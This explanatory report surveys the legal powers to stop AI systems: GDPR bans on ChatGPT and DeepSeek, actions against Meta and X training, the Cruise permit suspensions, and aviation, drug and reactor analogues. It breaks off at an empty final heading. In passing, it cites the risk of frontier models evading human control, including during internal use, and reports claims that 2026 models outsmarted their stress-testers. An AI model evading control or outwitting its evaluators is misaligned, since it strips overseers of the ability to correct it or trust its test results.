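# Legal authority to suspend AI systems, and whether it reaches frontier model training and release

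## What it takes to order an AI system stopped

A stop order is a binding instruction from a public authority to halt the training, internal use, release or continued offering of an AI system. Governments have issued many such orders, including against chatbots, driverless cars and face-recognition tools. They have mostly used laws about other subjects, such as privacy, road safety, public purchasing and police oversight, and have mostly acted against systems that people were already using.

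Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, trained with very large amounts of computing power. They are a harder case because of the fear that the first serious harm from one could be a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and a model that evades human control. Its definition includes models that *could* have such abilities as well as models that do, because many of the precautions it proposes would be taken before anyone knows what a given model can do. A government that shares this view will want to act early, but it may not have the legal authority to do so.

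### A power and its wording

A public body may act only under a legal authority, meaning a power that a constitution, statute or regulation gives to a named body. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* quotes the Supreme Court's 2022 statement that American agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided". So even an official who correctly believes a model is dangerous cannot order it stopped unless a legal text grants that power.

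The statute's text also limits how far an order can go. A law that lets an inspector close a dirty kitchen does not let her close the bookshop next door, even if the wiring there is bad. The limits are less clear in real disputes, such as the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" or "prohibit" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. President Trump read the power to "regulate" "importation" as a power to set tariffs. The Court held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, and that Congress names tariffs explicitly when it means to delegate the power to impose them.

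The statute mentions bans on imports, which are harsher than tariffs, but the Court held that a tariff is a different kind of measure, so the power to ban imports did not include the power to impose tariffs on them. By the same reasoning, a power to forbid sending a model abroad would not, on its own, include a power to slow the model's training at home. Six justices joined that reading of the statute. Three of them also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires the executive to point to clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political weight. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so an agency that relies on a vague phrase can lose under either approach.

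### Four questions to put to any power

How useful a legal power is against a frontier model depends on who may use it, what it can stop, what the authority must show first (the trigger), and who can review the decision. These points are fairly clear for the 1977 statute. The President holds the power, which covers dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. Courts can review his actions, as they did in the suits that seven small businesses and twelve states brought against the tariffs.

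Powers over AI are often less clear. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) ask the first three questions about the "kill switches" that lawmakers now want, and find the answers dangerously unclear.

The body that knows most about a model may have no power over it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It cannot restrict them, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls in the same department, can restrict exports, but evaluating models is not its main job. If the center finds test results alarming, it has to persuade BIS to act.

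What a legal power can stop depends largely on what it regulates. Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes rules that apply to models, to uses and to companies. It gives SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as an example of regulating models, and HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, as an example of regulating uses. For frontier developers, it favours regulating the company. The choice affects when a power can be used. A power over companies can apply at any time while the company exists, including during training, whereas a power over uses, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, cannot apply until someone uses the model.

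Review matters because an order against a commercial model can harm its developer quickly, and a developer that wins in court after six months cannot recover the lost time. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists three likely grounds for challenging US restrictions on development and release: the First Amendment, which protects speech; administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions; and the Fourteenth Amendment.

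### How a model is trained, stored and served

Several of the legal disputes turn on plain technical facts about where a model is and what moves when somebody uses it.

Developers usually begin by training a model on a huge body of text and computer code to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right answer more likely. Specialised chips in data centres repeat this step an enormous number of times. Anderljung and colleagues note that this simple objective produces surprisingly broad abilities, and that dangerous ones can appear without anyone having predicted or noticed them.

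Training produces the model weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes as billions of learned numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy of the model. For legal purposes the weights are like a file that people can copy, steal, post online or alter. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights, and under a draft statute by Dean W. Ball a person who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the fine-tuned one. An order to stop "training" therefore has to specify which training it means, since work on a finished model may continue for as long as the model is in service.

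Most people use AI models without handling the weights. They type into a chatbot, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. A server receives the request, runs the model (a step called inference) and returns the answer. Ball's draft calls this arrangement hosted inference and lists three other ways to provide a model: releasing the weights for download, releasing them together with the code and training data under an open licence, and installing the model on the user's own device.

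With hosted inference, the weights stay on servers the developer owns or rents. Rozenshtein argues that an export control on the weights is the easiest kind to justify, because the weights are the technology itself, but that it would not reach ordinary users, who never receive them. It would reach the developer's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. He considers it far from clear whether using a model from abroad counts as an "export" at all. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, raises the same issue by asking whether the controlled item is the weights, the act of inference, or the capability.

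Whether an order works in practice also depends on where the model is hosted. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation on stopping a model at a known site: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks doing the same on a global scale is close to impossible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies may sit on machines in dozens of countries, and an order addressed to the developer does not affect them. According to LawAI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, American export rules also generally do not cover software that its maker has made available to the public without restriction. To be useful against an openly released model, a stop order therefore has to come before the release.

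### Where in a model's life an order can land

An authority might try to stop a training run, the developer's internal use of a finished model, the first release, or continued access after release.

During a training run there is no product and no customer, so laws that protect consumers or regulate goods on a market have little to apply to. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model that it has not offered to outsiders, for instance to write code or run experiments. A model can evade control at this stage too, although a company using its own tools can look harmless. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* lists the first models able to outsmart the people stress-testing them among the events of 2026. First release is a familiar point for regulators to act, since many fields of law already require approval before a product goes on sale.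 Most past orders against AI systems have applied to continued access, because by then there are users, complaints and often some injury to cite.

Other writers use different categories. LawAI separates hardware, the creation of models and their dissemination, while Anderljung and colleagues separate development, deployment and what follows deployment. Neither scheme has a separate category for internal use, so a statute based on either could miss it. Under LawAI's categories, for example, a company that finishes a model and keeps it for internal use is no longer creating the model but has not disseminated it either.

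### Orders, withdrawals and pauses

News reports use the word "suspension" for at least three different events. In the first, an authority issues a binding order, which has a legal basis, carries a penalty for disobedience, and can normally be challenged in court. In the second, a company withdraws a model because officials have pressured it to. Without an order, the officials need not cite a statute, and the company has no obvious decision to appeal. In the third, a company pauses work for its own reasons and may resume whenever it chooses.

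An order can be hard to tell from pressure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls nominally voluntary deals "jawboning" when companies accept them because officials hold undisclosed sanctions in reserve. The Center for American Progress, whose politics are quite different, says the current American system for reviewing models before release is "voluntary" in name only and that Congress gave it no explicit statutory basis. A single episode can also mix the types. In June 2026, an American order barred only foreign nationals from two models, but the developer, Anthropic, cut off everyone.

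Only a binding order is direct evidence of legal authority. If a company withdraws a system without such an order, this proves that the government had leverage, but the leverage may have come from contracts, publicity or the threat of an unrelated investigation. An order that nobody challenged proves only that an agency claimed a power and a company chose to obey, and companies obey orders of doubtful legality for many commercial reasons.

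### What "before concrete harm" can mean

The law has several ways of saying when an authority may step in, and they differ greatly in how early they allow it.

Some powers do not require any harm. Under a licensing rule, an activity is unlawful until the authority permits it, so the applicant must approach the authority first. American export control works this way for listed items. LawAI counts more than 3,000 items that need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for export to some or all countries. An exporter who ships a listed chip without a required licence commits an offence even if the chip was going to a hospital.

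Other powers require the authority to show that harm is likely, and how hard that is depends on what counts as a risk. A trigger may refer only to what a system is capable of. One bill in Congress, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would allow shutdown of systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Capability is a weaker showing than likelihood, since a system can be capable of harm it will probably never cause. Hoefer distinguishes two forms of the test. The first requires only that a sensitive capability be present, while the second requires the government to show that the model adds materially to what an adversary could already do with tools available elsewhere.

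The argument for the added-risk test is that shutting down one of many similar models harms its maker greatly but denies an attacker very little. The argument against it is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so an agency that waits for proof that a capability is new may wait too long. Hoefer adds that agencies may drift towards a test of bare capability simply because it is much easier to run, since measuring added risk requires knowing what every comparable model in the world can do.

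A stricter rule requires the authority to show that harm is imminent. This suits a leaking chemical plant better than a model whose dangerous ability may go unnoticed until someone uses it. The strictest rules require harm to have already occurred. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the European Union's definition of a "serious incident", which covers events that have led to a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That definition governs incident reporting, not the stopping of models, but it is an example of a threshold based on past harm. The Atlantic Council's proposal for emergency orders is similar. It would require the executive to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a released model. Such a rule would protect companies well against arbitrary shutdowns,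 but read literally, it would also rule out any emergency order against a released model that had not yet hurt anyone.

A statute that requires likely or imminent harm may cover training but hardly ever permit an order to stop it, because evidence about a model is weaker at that stage. People can test a finished model and observe a released one, but in the middle of a training run the thing that might do harm does not fully exist. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, makes the general point that people would have to decide on a shutdown potentially before they have all the information. At the earliest stages, the powers that could realistically be used are those that require no harm, or those for which a forecast that the model will have a certain capability is enough.

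### The claim that no such power exists

Earlier AI bans relied on powers made for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority, for example, acted against ChatGPT in 2023 under privacy law. A common view is that no comparable power covers the development of frontier models. Whether that is legally correct depends on what a power must allow to count as comparable.

In a 2024 memorandum, LawAI considered whether the US government could track and license frontier hardware, models and their dissemination under existing law. Its short answer was "no", though it spent eleven sections on statutes that might each do part of the job, some of them admittedly long shots. Stopping one model once requires less, and a government can have the means to do it without a licensing system. The Atlantic Council's complaint is that the United States has no clear, public *process* for restricting a model.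 The government could still have the power to do so, and the lack of a process arguably makes that power more worrying.

Events since then have made the broad form of the claim harder to defend. BIS issued its export control order in June 2026, the European Union has had enforcement powers over the most capable models since August, and bills before Congress would create an explicit power to order AI systems stopped. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the June order at least plausible on its face, though he thinks a lasting power to switch models on and off would need a framework from Congress.

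## Data protection powers

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and defines both terms broadly. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person. Processing covers nearly everything a company can do with that information, including copying it from a website, training a model on it and receiving it in a user's question. The supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR in each member state can therefore act against a chatbot's developer.

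### How an authority issues a ban

Article 58(2) gives these authorities corrective powers. They can warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the rules, reprimand it, or order it to make its processing comply. Their strongest power, in point (f), is to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing".

Before using point (f) against an AI service, an authority must establish that the GDPR applies. The regulation covers processing connected with a company's establishment in the Union. It also covers companies with no establishment there if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. The authority must then identify the controller, who decides why and how to process the data, and find a rule that the processing breaks. Against AI developers, authorities usually look to Article 6, which requires a legal basis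 for any processing, and Articles 12 to 14, which require the controller to tell people what it does with their data. The authority must also choose a proportionate measure, and the company can challenge that choice in court.

The authority can ban unlawful processing without showing that anyone has been injured. Processing can be unlawful even when the people concerned have lost nothing and know nothing about it, so a ban can come very early. In its report on a talk by Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) said such orders might affect companies at least as much as the GDPR's better-known fines, which can reach 4 percent of global turnover. The IAPP added that such a far-reaching power would need clear procedural safeguards.

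Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead and involves the other authorities before it decides. OpenAI, Meta and X all have that establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the most important authority for a ban on any of them.

Article 66 allows any authority concerned to bypass the joint procedure in "exceptional circumstances" when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights and freedoms (The DPO Centre, *Article 66*). Its measures apply only in its own territory and for at most three months, and it must tell the other authorities and the European Commission its reasons without delay. If the authority thinks final measures are necessary, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together, for an urgent opinion or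 decision (IAPP, *Urgency Procedure*).

In May 2021, Hamburg's commissioner used Article 66 to provisionally ban Facebook from processing German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, according to JD Supra. Two months later, the Board declined to order final measures because it found that Hamburg had demonstrated neither a breach nor urgency. Article 66 thus lets an authority act faster when it can point to a breach, but urgency alone is not enough.

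### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The leak prompted the Garante's inquiry, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), but it was not one of the order's grounds.

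Garante Privacy (2023) made four complaints in its order. OpenAI gave no information to users or to the people whose data it had collected. It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms. ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes wrong, which made the processing inaccurate. OpenAI also did not check ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, so younger children could receive unsuitable answers. This last complaint is the closest to a claim of harm, but the authority alleged only exposure and identified no child who had suffered.

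The president signed the order alone, under an internal rule that let him act when there was no time to convene the four-member board. The rule required the board to ratify the measure within thirty days, which it did on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, objected in a mailing-list message, which Benedetto (2023) quotes, that the order never explained why the matter could not wait even for a board meeting. The criticism is fair, because the order calls the matter urgent several times but mentions no recent change that made delay dangerous, and ChatGPT had already been public for four months.

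The order took effect on receipt, under threat of criminal penalties and fines. It limited data processing and did not explicitly ban ChatGPT, but a chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Although the order was based partly on objections to training, it stopped access in only one country, and the finished model stayed on OpenAI's servers and remained available to users elsewhere.

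The case against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, moved faster still. On 28 January 2025 the authority asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, from which sources and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it in China. Garante Privacy's *IA*, which announced the request, described a possible risk to the data of millions of people. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the authority banned the processing.

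Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives the reasoning. Staff had confirmed that the app was gone but found that the website still worked from Italy and that registered users could still log in. The authority concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy, which was enough to bring it under the GDPR. It listed the breaches. The companies had not answered its main questions. Their privacy policy was available only in English, left out required information and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. They stored data in China without the required safeguards and had appointed no representative in the Union. The authority alleged no injury to anyone and made no finding about what the model could do.

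The order against DeepSeek is a "definitive" limitation, although the authority issued it urgently and kept its investigation open. The urgency may explain an error in the text, which dates the companies' privacy policy to December 2025, ten months after the order.

Italy could act alone in both cases because neither developer had a recognised establishment in the Union. Without one, there was no lead authority, and each national authority was competent on its own territory. Both orders therefore cite Article 58(2)(f) and neither relies on Article 66, so that article's three-month limit did not apply. The ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

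### The fine that a Rome court annulled

Italy's inquiry into OpenAI continued after ChatGPT came back, and in November 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on the first ground, that the authority no longer had competence to decide, and did not examine the other nine.

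The court had to decide whether Italy could still rule on its case after Ireland became the lead authority. OpenAI told the court that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the stop order, but the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. Italy had opened its sanctions case in January 2024 and decided it in November. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February, and that only continuing breaches had to go to Ireland. The judge disagreed. Relying on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion, she held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. She added that Italy's distinction would force a court to settle what kind of breach had occurred before it knew who was entitled to decide that question.

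OpenAI therefore won without the court finding that it had trained ChatGPT lawfully. The court also did not review the March 2023 stop order, because OpenAI had asked it to annul only the 2024 sanctions.

A *European Law Blog* critique of the judgment, summarised in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argues that the court removed one authority's competence without showing that another had gained it. Ireland's role as lead authority depends on the Irish establishment, which did not exist at the time of the conduct in question. If the critics are right, no authority can punish breaches from ChatGPT's launch. They give DeepSeek as the next possible case. About a dozen authorities are investigating it in parallel, and it could in theory defeat all of their pending fines by opening an office in one member state. The effect on Italy's ban is less clear. The ban is labelled "definitive", but the authority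 issued it before finishing its inquiry, and a court would have to decide whether the ban counts as the final decision that fixes competence.

In practice, the judgment narrows which authorities can issue stop orders. The route Italy used in 2023 is now closed against OpenAI and any other developer with a recognised establishment elsewhere in the Union. The court named Article 66 as one of the few exceptions, so the Italian authority could still impose a three-month ban if it could show urgency. The lead authority would normally have to impose any longer ban, and for the largest American companies that is usually the Irish authority. Authorities can still impose fines where the rules on competence allow it. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported in July 2026 that the Italian authority had fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000.

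### Orders aimed at training

Regulators have also acted directly against training, most clearly in Brazil. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that let it train generative AI on users' personal data, and to stop such processing throughout the country. The fine for noncompliance was 50,000 reais a day. The ANPD acted under Brazil's data protection statute, and its complaints resembled Italy's. It cited a doubtful legal basis, poor information, obstacles to objecting, and the use of children's data without adequate safeguards. It also found an imminent risk of serious harm to users' fundamental rights that would be irreparable or hard to repair. The GDPR's point (f) requires less than this, though the harm was to rights and the ANPD did not have to identify anyone who had lost money or suffered damage to their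 health. The ANPD suspended the order at the end of August.

In Europe, Meta paused the same plan under pressure from the Irish authority, which had statutory powers but did not issue an order. Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

Two months later the Irish authority did go to court. It made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. The authority applied under a section of Ireland's Data Protection Act that covers urgent threats to people's rights. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time any lead authority had used such powers against AI. X agreed to stop using the posts permanently, which ended the proceedings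 in September 2024. The statute allows the authority to seek a court order against training, but no judge has ruled on how far that power extends.

These measures cut off a source of text, but the developers continued to train models on other text. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, in July 2024, while it was under the Brazilian order and had paused its European plan. An authority that wanted to stop a whole training run on privacy grounds would need a breach affecting the whole dataset, or so much of it that the developer could not separate out the lawful part.

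The only court that has directly considered the legality of such training allowed it to proceed. When Meta prepared to resume training in May 2025, a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. After a summary examination, it found that Meta could rely on "legitimate interests", the GDPR's most flexible legal basis, which permits processing that serves a genuine interest of the company unless the interests and rights of the people affected outweigh it. The judges saw no less intrusive way for Meta to achieve its aim equally effectively, and they gave weight to the steps it had taken to reduce the effect, including letting users object. They also rejected an argument about combining data from two services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

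This was an interim ruling by one regional court on a private association's application, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could disagree. It still shows that a case of this kind depends on whether the training is lawful. The association lost once the court provisionally accepted that it was, because neither law the association invoked lets a court stop lawful training on the ground that the resulting model might be too capable.

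### Models that a developer has already trained unlawfully

The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board whether a breach of data protection law during training affects the lawfulness of the finished model. The Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

The Board first considered whether a trained model itself contains personal data, and declined to treat all models as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data in its training set from it, either directly or through queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case.

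It then separated three situations. In the first, the developer keeps personal data in the model and uses the model itself, so an authority has to ask whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. In the second, another company deploys the model. That company should have appropriately checked how the developer trained it, and what it knew or ought to have known affects whether its own use is lawful. In the third, the developer makes the model truly anonymous. If running the model then involves no further personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the original breach does not affect that operation. If users type in personal data, the GDPR applies to that new processing, but the original breach should not make it unlawful.

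The Board listed remedies beyond fines for breaches during training. An authority may temporarily limit processing or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has also obtained the deletion of models, under consumer protection law. The Board's opinions do not bind courts as legislation would, but the Tribunale di Roma treated the 2019 opinion as authoritative guidance, and a court might well give this one similar weight.

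Lawmakers have since considered making training easier to justify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. The package would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information that identifies a person to one company would not automatically be personal data when held by another company that could not identify anyone from it. Both changes would give privacy authorities fewer grounds for a stop order. In the same month, the European Union (2025) adopted a separate regulation that adds procedural rules for enforcing the GDPR.

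### A dangerous model with lawful data

Suppose a developer has a sound legal basis for using all the personal data in its training set, informs people properly, respects their objections and stores the data securely. Tests then show that the model can give a non-expert workable help in making a pathogen more contagious. A privacy authority may have jurisdiction over the model because it contains personal data, but it has no breach of data protection law to justify a ban.

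The GDPR's rules on risk assessment offer the most promising way around this. Article 35 requires a company to assess in advance any processing likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". That phrase covers more than privacy, and the GDPR's preamble lists physical damage among the possible consequences. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company has not reduced, Article 36 requires it to consult the authority before it starts processing. If the authority thinks the planned processing would break the GDPR, it may use any of its Article 58 powers, including a ban, so in theory it could stop a training run before it begins.

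These powers cover only risks that come from processing personal data. A model learns about pathogens mainly from scientific text, which would be just as dangerous if the developer deleted every author's name. An authority could argue that it should treat training as a single operation and assess all the consequences together. No authority has taken that view in a reported order, and a court would probably see it as an attempt to turn a privacy statute into a general law on dangerous technology.

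If a developer has broken the GDPR, the authority can issue a ban, which can cover training. But the developer can fix the breach without making the model less dangerous. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine requirements for OpenAI, all concerning information, data rights, legal basis or children's access. The authority had no reason to ask what the model could do, and it probably could not lawfully have kept the ban in place because of the model's capabilities once OpenAI had complied.

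Defenders of the privacy route can reply that a perfectly lawful model is only hypothetical. Developers train large models on vast amounts of text from the web, which is full of names, biographies, photographs and gossip. They can hardly inform each person individually, and models also make false statements about real people, which was one of Italy's complaints in 2023. Even a model trained on no personal data would process some as soon as users began to type. On this view, an authority that wanted to stop a dangerous model could nearly always find a breach.

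This argument is right about jurisdiction and partly right about breaches. It is a weaker basis for stopping a model than it looks, because the presence of personal data only entitles the authority to investigate. Opinion 28/2024 and the Cologne judgment both accept that training on personal data can be lawful. Remedies must also be proportionate, so a minor breach would not normally justify banning an entire model. European administrative law also forbids authorities from using a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. If an authority publicly raised concerns about bioweapons and then banned a model over its privacy notice, the developer would have an obvious ground of appeal.

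Privacy regulators could still delay a developer. Italy took two days to act against DeepSeek, and Meta's European pause lasted most of a year. If a developer had committed a serious breach, a ban of even a few weeks might give another body time to find a better legal basis, possibly under the EU's AI Act. However, the developer might comply by withdrawing from the country, as OpenAI did in 2023, and continue training elsewhere.

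A model that an American company trains and uses only in-house is even harder to reach. Because the company does not offer the model to anyone in Europe, an authority would have to connect the training with the company's European establishment or with another service it sells there. It is unsettled how strong that connection must be. OpenAI disputed that the GDPR applied even to the launch of ChatGPT, and the Tribunale di Roma did not decide the point.

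Of the privacy remedies, erasing the model would do the most against a dangerous ability, because it destroys the ability along with the personal data. Like any order addressed to the developer, an erasure order would not reach copies that outsiders had already downloaded. The developer could also retrain on a cleaned dataset, which would take some months and a great deal of computing power, and obtain a lawful model with the same knowledge of pathogens.

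## Operating permits

Under the GDPR, an authority has to find a breach before it can stop an activity. Under a permit system, like export licensing, the state can prevent an activity by refusing a permit and end it by withdrawing one. The applicant has to supply evidence of safety, and if that evidence is weak, the regulator can refuse without showing that the activity is dangerous.

This advantage shrinks once the regulator has granted the permit. The federal Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it before it begins to withdraw the licence. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Immediate suspensions depend on exceptions of this kind, so a permit's usefulness in an emergency depends on the conditions that allow the agency to suspend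 it.

### The legal basis for suspending Cruise

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended two permits belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. Both orders cite section 38750(d)(3) of the state's Vehicle Code, which lets the DMV make rules for suspending permits. Those rules, in Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, contain the grounds for suspension.

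California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites two grounds for suspending Cruise's deployment permit, which allowed the company to run a commercial service. The DMV could suspend immediately if it determined from the vehicles' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation" (section 228.20(b)(6)), or if the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information (section 228.20(b)(3)). The DMV found that at a meeting about a collision with a pedestrian, Cruise had failed to disclose that its car moved again after first stopping. Officials learned of the movement from another agency.

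The other permit covered tests without a driver. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for that permit relied on section 227.42(b)(5), which concerned acts or omissions that make testing "an unreasonable risk to the public", and on section 227.42(c), which required immediate suspension when necessary for road safety. The car in the collision had been running under the deployment permit, and the order alleged no injury by any test car. The DMV reasoned that the test cars might have the same fault, and that letting them continue before it could determine whether they were safe was an unreasonable risk. The DMV's uncertainty therefore counted against the company, an argument that would have been harder to make if the DMV had needed to prove a breach.

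Both orders covered public roads only, so Cruise could still develop its software and drive on private land. It also kept a third permit, for tests with a safety driver on board. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date for the suspensions, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems.

The regulations gave the manufacturer the right to a hearing. Cruise had five days to request one on the deployment permit, and the DMV then had to hold it within 21 days. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on the testing permit. Neither request would have lifted the suspension in the meantime.

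### What the California rules require in 2026

Those section numbers now cover different rules. The state approved a rewrite of the regulations on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, suspension has moved from section 228.20 to 228.24 and the hearing procedure from 228.22 to 228.26. In the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, suspension is now in section 227.48 and hearings are in 227.50.

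The grounds for suspension have also changed. The DMV can still suspend a deployment permit immediately for misrepresentation of safety information, but a determination that deployment poses an "imminent hazard" has replaced the "not safe" ground. Section 227.02(gg) defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of causing or worsening a severe injury unless the DMV intervenes before it can finish investigating. The DMV can also still suspend a permit for an "unreasonable risk", but normally only after written notice of 30 days for deployment or 15 days for testing.

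The DMV could therefore still suspend Cruise's deployment permit on the same day by relying on the misrepresentation. Suspending the testing permit that quickly would be harder. The DMV could act before finishing its inquiry only if it had grounds to think severe injury was substantially likely, and not knowing whether the test cars shared a fault might not be enough.

If the DMV suspends a deployment permit immediately, the manufacturer has to show at the hearing why the suspension should not continue. The DMV's director, or a staff member the director picks, conducts the hearing, so the first review is internal. The new rules also allow partial restrictions, such as requiring a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a person in the car.

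An applicant for a deployment permit now has to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must also have tested the cars on public roads, and most light vehicles need at least 50,000 miles of testing. The permit covers only what the application describes. A manufacturer that wants to raise a car's top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or to operate in a new area, has to apply again. If it deploys undisclosed autonomous functions, the DMV may suspend the permit immediately without having to show that those functions are dangerous.

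### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Three federal systems allow a regulator to act before anyone is hurt.

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must find that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's standards. When it issues the certificate, the FAA already has the manufacturer's drawings, calculations and flight-test results, and it later receives reports of failures in service. Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, it may suspend a certificate if, after reinspection or reinvestigation, it decides that air safety and the public interest require this. Section 46105(c) lets it issue orders immediately when it believes that "an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce", and neither section requires an injury to have occurred.

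The certificate holder can appeal a suspension to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, where the FAA has the burden of proof. An appeal normally puts the order on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order applies at once, but the holder has 48 hours to contest the emergency, and the Board must rule on that challenge within five days. This process is much faster than most court proceedings and gives a company an independent check that California's hearing lacks.

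Drug law regulates trials and sales separately. Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan and its earlier results, mostly from laboratory and animal studies. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. One ground for a hold is that the drug represents "an unreasonable risk to the safety of the subjects". Before selling the drug, the company must submit adequate safety tests and substantial evidence that the drug works.

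The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if new evidence shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". That evidence can come from test methods that did not exist when the FDA approved the drug. Immediate suspension requires a finding of an "imminent hazard to the public health", which under the statute only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can make. Under FDA regulations, a hazard can be imminent before the expected injury occurs.

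The Atomic Energy Act applies earlier in a project, requiring a company to get a permit to build a commercial reactor as well as a licence to run one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must refuse a licence that it considers "inimical" to national security or public health and safety. Under section 186, it may also revoke a licence over any condition, including one found in an inspection, that would have justified refusing the original application.

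The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds a detailed safety analysis of each plant, and an error in that analysis can justify a shutdown. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to close, without any earthquake or pipe failure, because engineers had designed their piping with a computer program that combined earthquake forces incorrectly.

Each system also begins to apply at a different stage, which determines what it could stop if Congress copied it for AI. Drug law lets a company make a compound and test it in its own laboratory without permission, so an equivalent law for AI might not cover training or internal use. Aviation law covers the manufacturer's own test flights, which resemble internal use. Only reactor law requires permission to build, so it would be the natural model for a permit to train.

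### Frontier models and the missing permit

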